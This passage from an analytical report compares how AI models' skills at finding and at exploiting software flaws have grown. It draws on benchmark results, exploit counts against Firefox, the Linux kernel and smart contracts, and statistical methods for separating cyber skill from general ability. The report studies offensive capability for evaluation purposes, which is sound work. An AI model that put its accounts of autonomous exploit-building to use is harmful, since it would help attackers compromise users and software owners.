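Another possible explanation is that the training data included some of the flaws. Most of EVMbench's flaws were public before the models' release, while all 22 thefts happened afterwards. If a model's training data described a flaw, the model effectively starts with a hint that the tester doesn't know about. This raises its unaided rate and makes the search look easier than it is. If the data also included a working exploit, the model's informed rate rises too.

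The usual check is to compare a model's success on flaws that became public before and after its training cutoff (the date when its training data ends). Shi and colleagues did this for stage 3 of CyberGym-E2E:

| Configuration | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 budget | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 budget | 21.7% | 13.0% |

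None of the differences is statistically significant, which Shi and colleagues say agrees with findings from other security benchmarks. The almost identical rates for Opus 4.5 are reassuring, but GPT-5.2's success rate fell by two fifths. The reported percentages and significance tests imply that only about 46 flaws came after GPT-5.2's cutoff, so the data are consistent both with no effect of memory and with a drop of almost 20 percentage points.

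This comparison is also weak evidence about smart contracts. The flaws in CyberGym-E2E are memory errors, and remembering a description of one doesn't give a model the exact bytes that crash the program. But smart-contract thefts often have public write-ups with working attack code, so remembering a write-up could help much more.

BountyBench suggests that a vague memory of a flaw can be of little help. Zhang and colleagues found 192 detection runs in which an agent mentioned a flaw's public identifier, and the identifier was correct in 49. The agent managed to demonstrate the flaw in only three of those 49 runs, all on the curl flaw whose title included the identifier. The models were from early 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the same memory.

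Using only flaws from after the cutoff removes most of the problem, but it may not remove all of it. Huang and colleagues point out that models can still benefit indirectly from related write-ups. A new theft may repeat an old trick, in which case some of the model's success would come from having read about the trick, though human attackers have this advantage too.

### SCONE-bench and the 12 later thefts

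Memory can't be the whole explanation, because models have exploited many contracts that thieves attacked only after the models' cutoffs. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent has to find a flaw in a given contract and write a script that makes a profit on a simulated blockchain. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts exploited after 1 June 2025, which the researchers treat as the model's cutoff.

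The same study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found the same two new flaws and exploited them in simulation, for a total of $3,694. Neither model could have read about these flaws, so this is the clearest evidence that models can find and exploit a flaw without remembering it. It is weak evidence of how often they can do so, because nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts had a flaw worth exploiting.

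Cheng and colleagues used an updated version of SCONE-bench for the test in which Mythos Preview exploited all 12 post-cutoff contracts. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit the Truebit contract, and no other model exploited Makina. So Mythos Preview had no search or construction failures on these 12 contracts, at least when it had eight attempts.

Part of the contrast with Peng and colleagues' result is that Mythos Preview is a much stronger model than any they tested. But this can't explain why Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts in SCONE-bench while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded on none of the 22 thefts. The tests also differ in design:

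| | Peng and colleagues' 22 thefts | Original SCONE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per contract | 1 | Up to 8 |
| Time limit | 6 hours | 60 minutes |
| Money at the start | Agent has to prepare the tokens for the attack | 1,000,000 ether or BNB (two cryptocurrencies) |
| Help with the contract's state | Agent looks up the data it needs | Balances, settings and exchange data supplied |
| Required profit | Any net profit | At least 0.1 ether or BNB |

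The number of attempts matters, but it probably doesn't fully explain the gap. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 65% success rate over eight attempts would mean about 12% per attempt. At that rate, Peng and colleagues' 110 attempts would have produced about 13 successes, not zero. The time limit can't explain the gap either, since their agents had six times as long.

The starting money is a more likely cause. Some thefts briefly require a great deal of money, which attackers usually borrow and repay within a single transaction. Arranging such loans was one of the steps the agents failed at in Peng and colleagues' test. SCONE-bench gives agents a million ether, so they can often skip the loan. This makes construction easier, much as a description makes the search easier. The supplied data has a similar effect, because agents in the other test spent much of their time looking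 up such data.

The choice of contracts may matter too. SCONE-bench draws on a public collection of attacks already reproduced as working scripts, and it excludes cases that an agent couldn't be expected to solve, such as thefts that relied on stolen passwords or keys. Peng and colleagues also required each attack to be reproducible, but they drew on other sources. Nobody can say which set is harder without running the same model on both.

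SCONE-bench also shows that two models can find and exploit the same flaw but take different amounts of money, a difference that a test recording only success or failure would not measure. On the FPC contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated money, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for other pools of money that the same flaw exposed.

One could settle the disagreement directly by running Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the 22 thefts with and without a description of the flaw, and with and without a large sum of starting money. If the description made the bigger difference, finding the flaw would be the main obstacle on these contracts. If the money did, much of the difficulty would be financing an attack that the model already understood.

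## Tracking both skills from one model generation to the next

Comparing a model with its predecessors shows whether detection and exploitation improve together. But evaluations rarely measure the two skills on the same scale. Even if a company announced that its new model found twelve times as many flaws as the old one and wrote ninety times as many exploits, it could still be unclear which skill had improved more.

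### Growth on different scales

Suppose an invented model's detection score rises from 90% to 95% and its exploitation score from 10% to 18%. In percentage points, exploitation improved more, by 8 against 5. But the new model misses only half as many flaws as the old one, while it fails at exploitation only 9% less often, so by that measure detection improved far more. Odds treat the two ends of the scale more evenly:

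odds = success rate ÷ failure rate

The detection odds rise from 9 to 19 and the exploitation odds from 0.11 to 0.22, so each skill roughly doubled.

Odds don't help if a test has a hidden ceiling. If 5% of the flaws in the detection test have wrong labels, the best possible score is 95%, and models will seem to stop improving once they reach it. Epoch AI corrects for this when it combines benchmarks. It treats 95% as full marks on CyberGym because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague. On ExploitGym it uses 65%, because the benchmark's makers privately estimated that 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution. If 65% is the maximum, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is about two thirds of it.

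Scores near zero can also mislead, because a test of complete exploits gives no credit until every step works. If an exploit takes ten steps and each is equally hard, steady improvement at the single steps looks like this:

| Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that exploitation had barely existed and then suddenly appeared.

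### The Firefox flaws

The clearest case of uneven growth comes from two Claude models. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching Firefox for flaws as part of a collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla, the browser's developer. It scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the researchers sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, of which 14 were high-severity, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

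Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to exploit them to read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded in two of several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits were crude, because the test environment lacked Firefox's sandbox and some other defences. Anthropic wrote that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that the gap was unlikely to last very long.

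It lasted about a month. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported the same experiment with a new model, Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but didn't complete the exploit.

Both models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, so better searching can't explain the difference. Its size depends on the number of attempts, which Anthropic gives only as "several hundred". If each model made 300 attempts, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 60%, and the odds rose more than 200-fold. If each exploit took ten equally hard steps, success at each step would have risen from 61% to 95%, which is still a big improvement but a less startling one. Anthropic also counted exploits rather than distinct flaws,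 so a few easy flaws could account for many of the 181.

The rerun didn't test discovery. The nearest comparison for discovery is in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, about twelve times the 22 from Opus 4.6. But the effort wasn't the same. According to pancake's *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the fixes in Firefox 150 followed roughly two months of work by over 100 developers. On the other hand, testing with Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the easier flaws. Exploits rose 90-fold and discoveries 12-fold, but the two ratios aren't comparable measures of how much each skill grew, because the exploit test had a fixed set of flaws and the search for new flaws had neither a fixed set nor a fixed budget.

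### Crashes and control on the same targets

Anthropic's test on open-source software is a better comparison because it holds the number of runs constant and records several levels of success. The models get one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic grades the worst crash they cause on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control of the program's execution at tier 5.

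| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as either older model. Causing a crash requires both finding a flaw and triggering it, so the increase can't be credited to detection alone. But a model given no description of a flaw has to find one first, so it seems unlikely that crashes would more than double without much better detection.

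The extra crashes alone don't explain the ten cases of full control. If Opus 4.6 had gained control in the same share of its crashes as Mythos Preview, it would have done so four or five times, and the chance of getting zero would be only about 1%. This assumes that the two models' crashes were equally exploitable. Mythos Preview may have found more exploitable flaws, in which case its skill at discovery helped its exploitation score.

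So both skills appear to have improved between these models, exploitation more than finding. Early users had a similar impression, telling Axios in *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models stood out for working faster and at greater scale, and for increasingly turning flaws into working exploits.

### Seven months ahead of trend

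A single pair of models can't show whether this jump broke with past progress. To find out, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Such an index can place models on a common scale even when no single benchmark suits all of them, since easy benchmarks separate the weaker models and hard ones the stronger. The distance from the trend can then be expressed in time:

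months ahead = (model's score − score expected at its release) ÷ expected gain per month

If the trend rose by 2 points a month, for example, a model 14 points above it would be seven months ahead.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but both depend on the same trend line, so the overlap doesn't mean the two models might be equal. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some people had thought otherwise, partly because they relied on benchmarks where models already scored near the maximum, and partly because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

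On this scale, progress looks unusually fast. Mythos Preview reached its score in April 2026, while a model on the trend line would have reached it around November. That is a large departure from the trend, but a much less abrupt change than the rise from two exploits to 181.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, which is unrelated to the company AISLE) tests models on a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview also completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

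Models were already improving before Mythos Preview. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to get a hidden string. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level ones, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. On OpenAI's own challenges of this kind, scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

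Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploitation, and capture-the-flag challenges combine exploitation with detection. The index can show that exploitation sped up, but there is no equivalent measure of detection alone, so the two growth rates can't be compared.

### Better discovery or more searching

To track discovery, Epoch AI had to use records of real flaws, so it counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Late records may raise both figures.

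The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model was better at finding flaws, because

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

A 262% increase brings the total to 3.6 times the baseline. Organisations might have found just as many flaws by searching 3.6 times as much with an older model, at least while easy flaws remained. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so they almost certainly did search more. Epoch AI therefore called the practical gain in discovery unclear, though it thought Mythos Preview produced fewer false positives and rated severity more accurately.

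Glasswing's totals have the same problem. In its first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high-severity or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real. These numbers show that the model finds many real flaws, but an older model with the same budget might have found many of them too.

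These results also cast some doubt on how well Mythos Preview judges severity. Only 62.4% of the checked flaws were high-severity or critical, and the model had overrated nearly a third of the real ones. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with its rating for 89% of 198 flaws. The later sample is larger, but it includes only flaws that the model had rated as severe, which makes overrating easier to see.

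Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* goes further than Epoch AI. It rejects the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Without those details, the totals are hard to check. But three other pieces of evidence suggest that models had room to improve at finding flaws, and probably did improve.

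Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is the best comparison because each model had one run per entry point, so extra runs can't explain why Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes. But Mythos Preview may have used more computing power in each run, so the test shows better results per run, not necessarily per dollar.

The program-analysis tool radare2 is a real-world case. Its maintainer, pancake, reports having early access to OpenAI's security programme and fixing all the bugs it turned up. In October 2026 Anthropic's scanner, which uses a Mythos model, sent 372 more reports, and pancake spotted no false positives. Mythos Preview, by contrast, found little that was new in curl. Given the radare2 reports, the curl result can't show that earlier AI tools had found nearly everything in other projects. It is less clear how much of the difference is due to the model, since pancake also gives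 a lot of credit to Anthropic's scaffold.

The security company Echo tested three later models, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with the same scaffold on the same versions of three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models found 121 distinct potential issues after validation. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and one appeared in all three.

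The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many issues they missed. Suppose every model has the same chance p of finding any given issue, independently of the others. Then

issues found by two models ÷ issues found by one = p ÷ (1 − p)

Here the ratio is 20 ÷ 100, so p is one in six. Three such language models would together find 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, of all the issues. Since they found 121, the total would be about 290. This simple model also predicts that all three would find the same one or two issues, which is close to the actual result of one.

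The true number could be higher, because some issues are harder to find than others, or lower, if some of the 121 aren't real. But the low overlap makes it unlikely that discovery had reached a ceiling by late 2026. It doesn't show that the models were good at finding different kinds of flaws, since two runs of the same model might overlap just as little.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, tests whether other models can find, without help, nine flaws that Mythos Preview found. Because the flaws were chosen from those Mythos found, the other models can only match it or do worse, so the test can't show whether Mythos was better at finding flaws. A fair test would also include flaws that the other models found first.

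Nearly all this evidence comes from flaws that are easy to confirm, especially memory errors, and not from logic bugs such as missing permission checks. Models could have improved at finding logic bugs at quite a different rate. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

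### From Mythos Preview to the end of 2026

Later results weaken the case that either skill had stalled. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search of the Linux kernel. "Scout" and "analyst" agents looked for flaws, and later stages validated them, assessed whether they were exploitable and wrote patches. One run cost $1.2 million and validated 948 flaws that could let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built working exploits for all 948, at roughly $1,280 each.

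This is far more than models had managed on known kernel flaws that spring, when GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 in ExploitGym. But GPT-5.5 was assigned its flaws, whereas the agents in the new project could search the whole kernel and keep the flaws they could exploit. The 948 also leave out any real flaws that the system found but couldn't exploit.

OpenAI also compared models within the project and reports that stronger ones find more vulnerabilities. TechSpot (2026) reports that recorded flaws in the kernel have risen too, from around 500 per release to nearly 2,000. Like the increase in Epoch AI's data, this is partly because many more people are now searching with AI.

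Models that anyone can download can now exploit vulnerabilities too. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work out the flaws behind the fixes and attack the current version of Firefox. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. In every case, the attacker could read a file on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page.

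In February, Opus 4.6 had rarely succeeded even with Firefox's sandbox removed. Eight months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could successfully attack the complete browser. The comparison isn't exact, because GLM-5.3 had much more time and Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments. Published fixes alone also weren't enough to attack the most recent versions, which required a separate, unpublished flaw. Similar attempts on Chrome with the same model failed after about $100,000 of computing.

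Progress in the two skills can be uneven. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CyberGym requires models to trigger a crash, so the difference is not purely between detection and exploitation, but it fits a pattern in which models master the early stages of an attack before the later ones.

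Another way to measure progress in months is the gap between open and closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used its own tests and slightly older open models, and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays about this size, an exploitation skill that appears in a restricted model will be available to everyone within about half a year.

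Claude, GPT and Gemini models can be tracked on one scale with CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks. Epoch AI collected the first four scores below, and the GPT scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
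| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra's odds of success are almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also improved on Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category. Neither test scores detection and exploitation separately.

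### Together, with a lag, or past a threshold

Detection and exploitation have both improved across recent generations. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz results are the best evidence, because the same models attempted the same targets with the same number of runs, and both crashes and full control became more common. Exploitation improved much more than detection between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, though.

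For well-defended software written in languages prone to memory errors, exploitation looks most like a skill that lags behind discovery. In February, Opus 4.6 could find serious Firefox flaws but rarely exploit them. By April, Mythos Preview could exploit them often. Even then, discovery remained ahead. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview found in software for running virtual machines but couldn't turn into a working exploit.

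The lag may not apply to other kinds of software. BountyBench mostly involves web applications and similar systems, and its agents did far better with a full report of the flaw than without one. This suggests that finding the flaw was often the harder part. Exploiting a web flaw may take only a few correct requests, whereas a browser exploit has to get past several layers of defence.

The evidence for a threshold is a set of results that rose from almost nothing: 181 Firefox exploits, ten cases of full control and three completed network attacks. These results count only complete successes. Progress was more gradual on measures that give partial credit, such as AISI's count of steps. Epoch AI's index does show that exploitation sped up, so scoring doesn't fully explain the jump. But fast improvement at many separate steps would produce the same results, without a new kind of ability suddenly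 appearing in April 2026. The threshold still matters to attackers and defenders, because an exploit that fails at the last step is of little use.

Developers can also change the balance between the skills through training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in finding new flaws and developing exploits. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding and demonstrating severe new flaws, but did worse on a test of discovery and report writing. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model's shorter reports, so its writing may have declined rather than its discovery. GPT-5.6-Cyber also trailed Sol on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. If extra training can raise one exploitation score without raising another, a new model's gains in one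 skill don't reliably predict its gains in the other.

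## Separating the two skills from general ability

Newer and larger models do better than older and smaller ones at most tasks, so their scores for finding flaws and for exploiting them can rise together even if the two skills have nothing special in common. General ability is then a confound, a third factor that affects both scores and makes them correlate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

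A developer who wants to weaken exploitation without harming detection needs to control for general ability, to learn whether the two skills share anything narrower. A bank that wants to know whether next year's models will both find and exploit more flaws can skip this step, since general ability will probably keep raising both skills.

### Partial correlation

The usual statistical method of controlling for general ability is partial correlation. It uses linear regression to predict each model's detection and exploitation scores from a measure of general ability, such as a coding benchmark, then correlates the errors of the two predictions. The partial correlation is positive if models that find more flaws than expected from their coding scores also tend to exploit more than expected.

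Three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. With d for detection, e for exploitation and g for general ability,

partial correlation = (r_de − r_dg × r_eg) ÷ √[(1 − r_dg²) × (1 − r_eg²)]

In an invented study, detection and exploitation correlate at 0.80. General coding correlates with detection at 0.85 and with exploitation at 0.90. Then

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) ÷ √[(1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.90²)] = 0.035 ÷ 0.230 = 0.15

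The 0.80 looked like strong evidence of a link between the two skills, but general coding accounts for nearly all of it.

Controlling for a coding benchmark removes only what the benchmark measures. If stronger models are also more persistent on long tasks, and the benchmark has only short ones, persistence will still inflate the correlation. The method can also remove too much, because the benchmark measures the ability to understand code, which is one of the main reasons to expect detection and exploitation to go together. So a partial correlation of 0.15 wouldn't mean that a developer could easily remove one skill and keep the other. If both depend on coding ability, the developer might have to damage the model's coding to weaken either.

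Measurement error can raise or lower the partial correlation. Suppose the coding benchmark in the example were noisier, with a reliability of 0.8, and everything else stayed the same. Its correlations with the two skills would fall to 0.76 and 0.80, and the partial correlation would rise from 0.15 to 0.49, because a noisy measure of general ability removes only part of the confound. If instead the two security tests each had a reliability of 0.8 and the coding benchmark were unchanged, the partial correlation would fall from 0.15 to 0.07.

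Security tests have plenty of such noise. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models to see how scores change when testers run and grade the benchmarks differently. Even the set of questions can vary. One benchmark, SecBench, reports 47,910 questions, but its makers released only 3,000, and the audit tested models on the 661 in English.

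Estimating a partial correlation also takes many models, because it depends on a small difference between much larger numbers. If detection and exploitation had correlated at 0.75 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would have been −0.07, and at 0.85 it would have been 0.37. Distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.15 from zero would take about 170 independent models. No security benchmark described so far has tested even a quarter that many on both skills.

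### Measuring general ability

One coding test is a narrow stand-in for general ability. Factor analysis builds a broader one from many tests. It starts with a table of models and their benchmark scores, puts the benchmarks on a common scale, and looks for a hidden quantity, called a factor, that would explain why the scores correlate. Each benchmark has a loading, which shows how closely it follows the factor. If two benchmarks share nothing except one factor, then

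expected correlation = loading of benchmark 1 × loading of benchmark 2

In the invented example, if general ability were the only link between detection and exploitation, their loadings of 0.85 and 0.90 on it would imply a correlation of 0.765 (0.85 × 0.90). Only the small amount by which the observed correlation exceeds 0.765 is evidence of a more specific link between the two skills.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor of general ability across the benchmarks of a public leaderboard. But scores on two of them, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, remained correlated after the study controlled for that factor, probably because both benchmarks depend on recalling and applying knowledge. If detection and exploitation are linked by more than general ability, scores on tests of the two skills would also have to remain correlated after controlling for it.

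Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, which is rare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises above that as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best match the observed scores. Epoch AI sets the capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. It warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very good in its own field.

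### How much one factor explains

Recent studies find one dominant factor in models' benchmark scores but differ on how much of the variance it explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, along with signs of two further factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half.

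The choice of benchmarks probably explains some of this spread. The 90% comes from five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, whereas Epoch AI's data also covered video, games and computer use. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most careful of these studies, measured how much of the general factor reflects when models were released. It used 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard and the 96 configurations that had scores on all of them. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone explained half of the differences between models on this factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, so it still dominated among models of similar age.

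Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other 11. Using several factors gave slightly better predictions than using one general factor with a linear method, but worse predictions with decision trees. A dominant factor doesn't rule out smaller, more specific ones, but the evidence for them here is modest.

This work barely covers security. Zhu's benchmarks cover professional tasks, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following, and Epoch AI says its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

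These studies still give a useful baseline. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. On CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of smart-contract attacks, the rank correlation between detection and exploitation was 0.77. This is the best evidence that the two skills go together across models, but it is no higher than the typical correlation between two benchmarks in the same category.

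### Removing general ability from CyberChainBench

Epoch AI has published a general index value for each of the ten models that Huang and colleagues tested, so we can calculate a partial correlation from real scores. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each model's scores are above or below what its general index predicts.

| Model | General index | Detection, compared with prediction | Exploitation, compared with prediction |
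|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | −2 | +2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | −1 | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | +2 | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | +2 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | +9 | −12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | −7 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | −12 | −19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | −1 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | +9 | +18 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 146.0 | 0 | +1 |

The general index correlates with detection at 0.85 and with exploitation at 0.65. Controlling for the index lowers the correlation between the two skills from 0.79 to 0.60. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that the skills have much in common beyond general ability, at least for smart contracts.

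The result is fragile, though. The 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.90, and much of the correlation comes from two models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did much better than predicted on both tasks, and Kimi K2.6, which did much worse on both. Without them, the partial correlation is −0.08. Differences in how many of the published attacks they had memorised might explain why the two models differ so much. The scaffold doesn't, because both ran in the same one.

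The general index is uncertain by about two points for most of these models. Correcting for this uncertainty, assuming the index has a reliability of 0.9, would lower the partial correlation only from 0.60 to 0.55, so the small number of models is a much bigger problem than noise in the index.

### Epoch AI's general and cyber indexes

Epoch AI also publishes a cyber version of its index, for which it added 34 security benchmarks. The cyber index can show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether cyber skill has grown faster than general ability over the years, because Epoch AI scales the two indexes to rise at the same overall pace.

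On the cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026. Epoch AI's general table has no value for it, but lists 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class released two months later. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the general index since September 2024. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, it would have been roughly two and a half months ahead of the general trend. By this comparison, its lead was much larger in cyber skill than in general ability.

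Compared with GPT-5.5, however, Mythos Preview may have been better at security by about as much as it was better at everything else. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by about three and a half months of progress on the cyber index. On the general index, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points, or a little over three months.

The two comparisons disagree because GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the cyber trend, by about three months, but about a month behind the general one. The latest models from both companies may be unusually good at security, or the two trend lines may not be comparable. Mythos Preview's general ability in April was probably a little below Fable 5's in June, which would make its cyber lead more unusual. It isn't clear from this evidence whether Mythos Preview's security skills were exceptional for a model of its general ability.

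A model's skill in one area can differ from its general index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models have consistently scored higher on software engineering than on their general index. They have usually scored lower on mathematics, although the mathematics scores of the recent Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general index.

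Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. If the deep explanation is right for security, a developer can't limit a model's exploitation ability without limiting the whole model, whereas if the contingent one is right, the developer could choose not to train for exploitation.

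### What developers say about the source of the skills

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the deep explanation. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its security capabilities, which emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." They add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

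A company could truthfully say this even if the training included many difficult programming tasks that happened to teach skills useful for writing exploits, such as debugging memory errors. The post's explanation is well informed because it comes from the people who built the model, but the post doesn't describe an experiment that compares training with and without such tasks.

Anthropic had explained earlier progress the same way. It wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as quoted by the LessWrong user baybar, that higher cyber scores were expected given the model's general gains in coding and in long tasks. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

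Despite that training, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't stand out at detection when Peng and colleagues re-evaluated EVMbench. Its four settings ranked between eighth and fourteenth of 15 on detection, but between third and seventh on exploitation. This is weak evidence about the effect of the training, because the scores were noisy, the benchmark covers only smart contracts, and nobody has published results for a version of the model without that training.

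A comparison of two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, comes closer to an experiment. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. The blogger thezvi reviewed the model's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and judged its cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6.

On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 captured 9 flags to Opus 4.6's 36, even though its general index is slightly higher. But on CyberChainBench, it did better than Opus 4.6 at both detection and exploitation. Anthropic's efforts may have weakened Opus 4.7 only at attacks on browsers, kernels and similar software. They may also be why it so often gave up early on ExploitGym.

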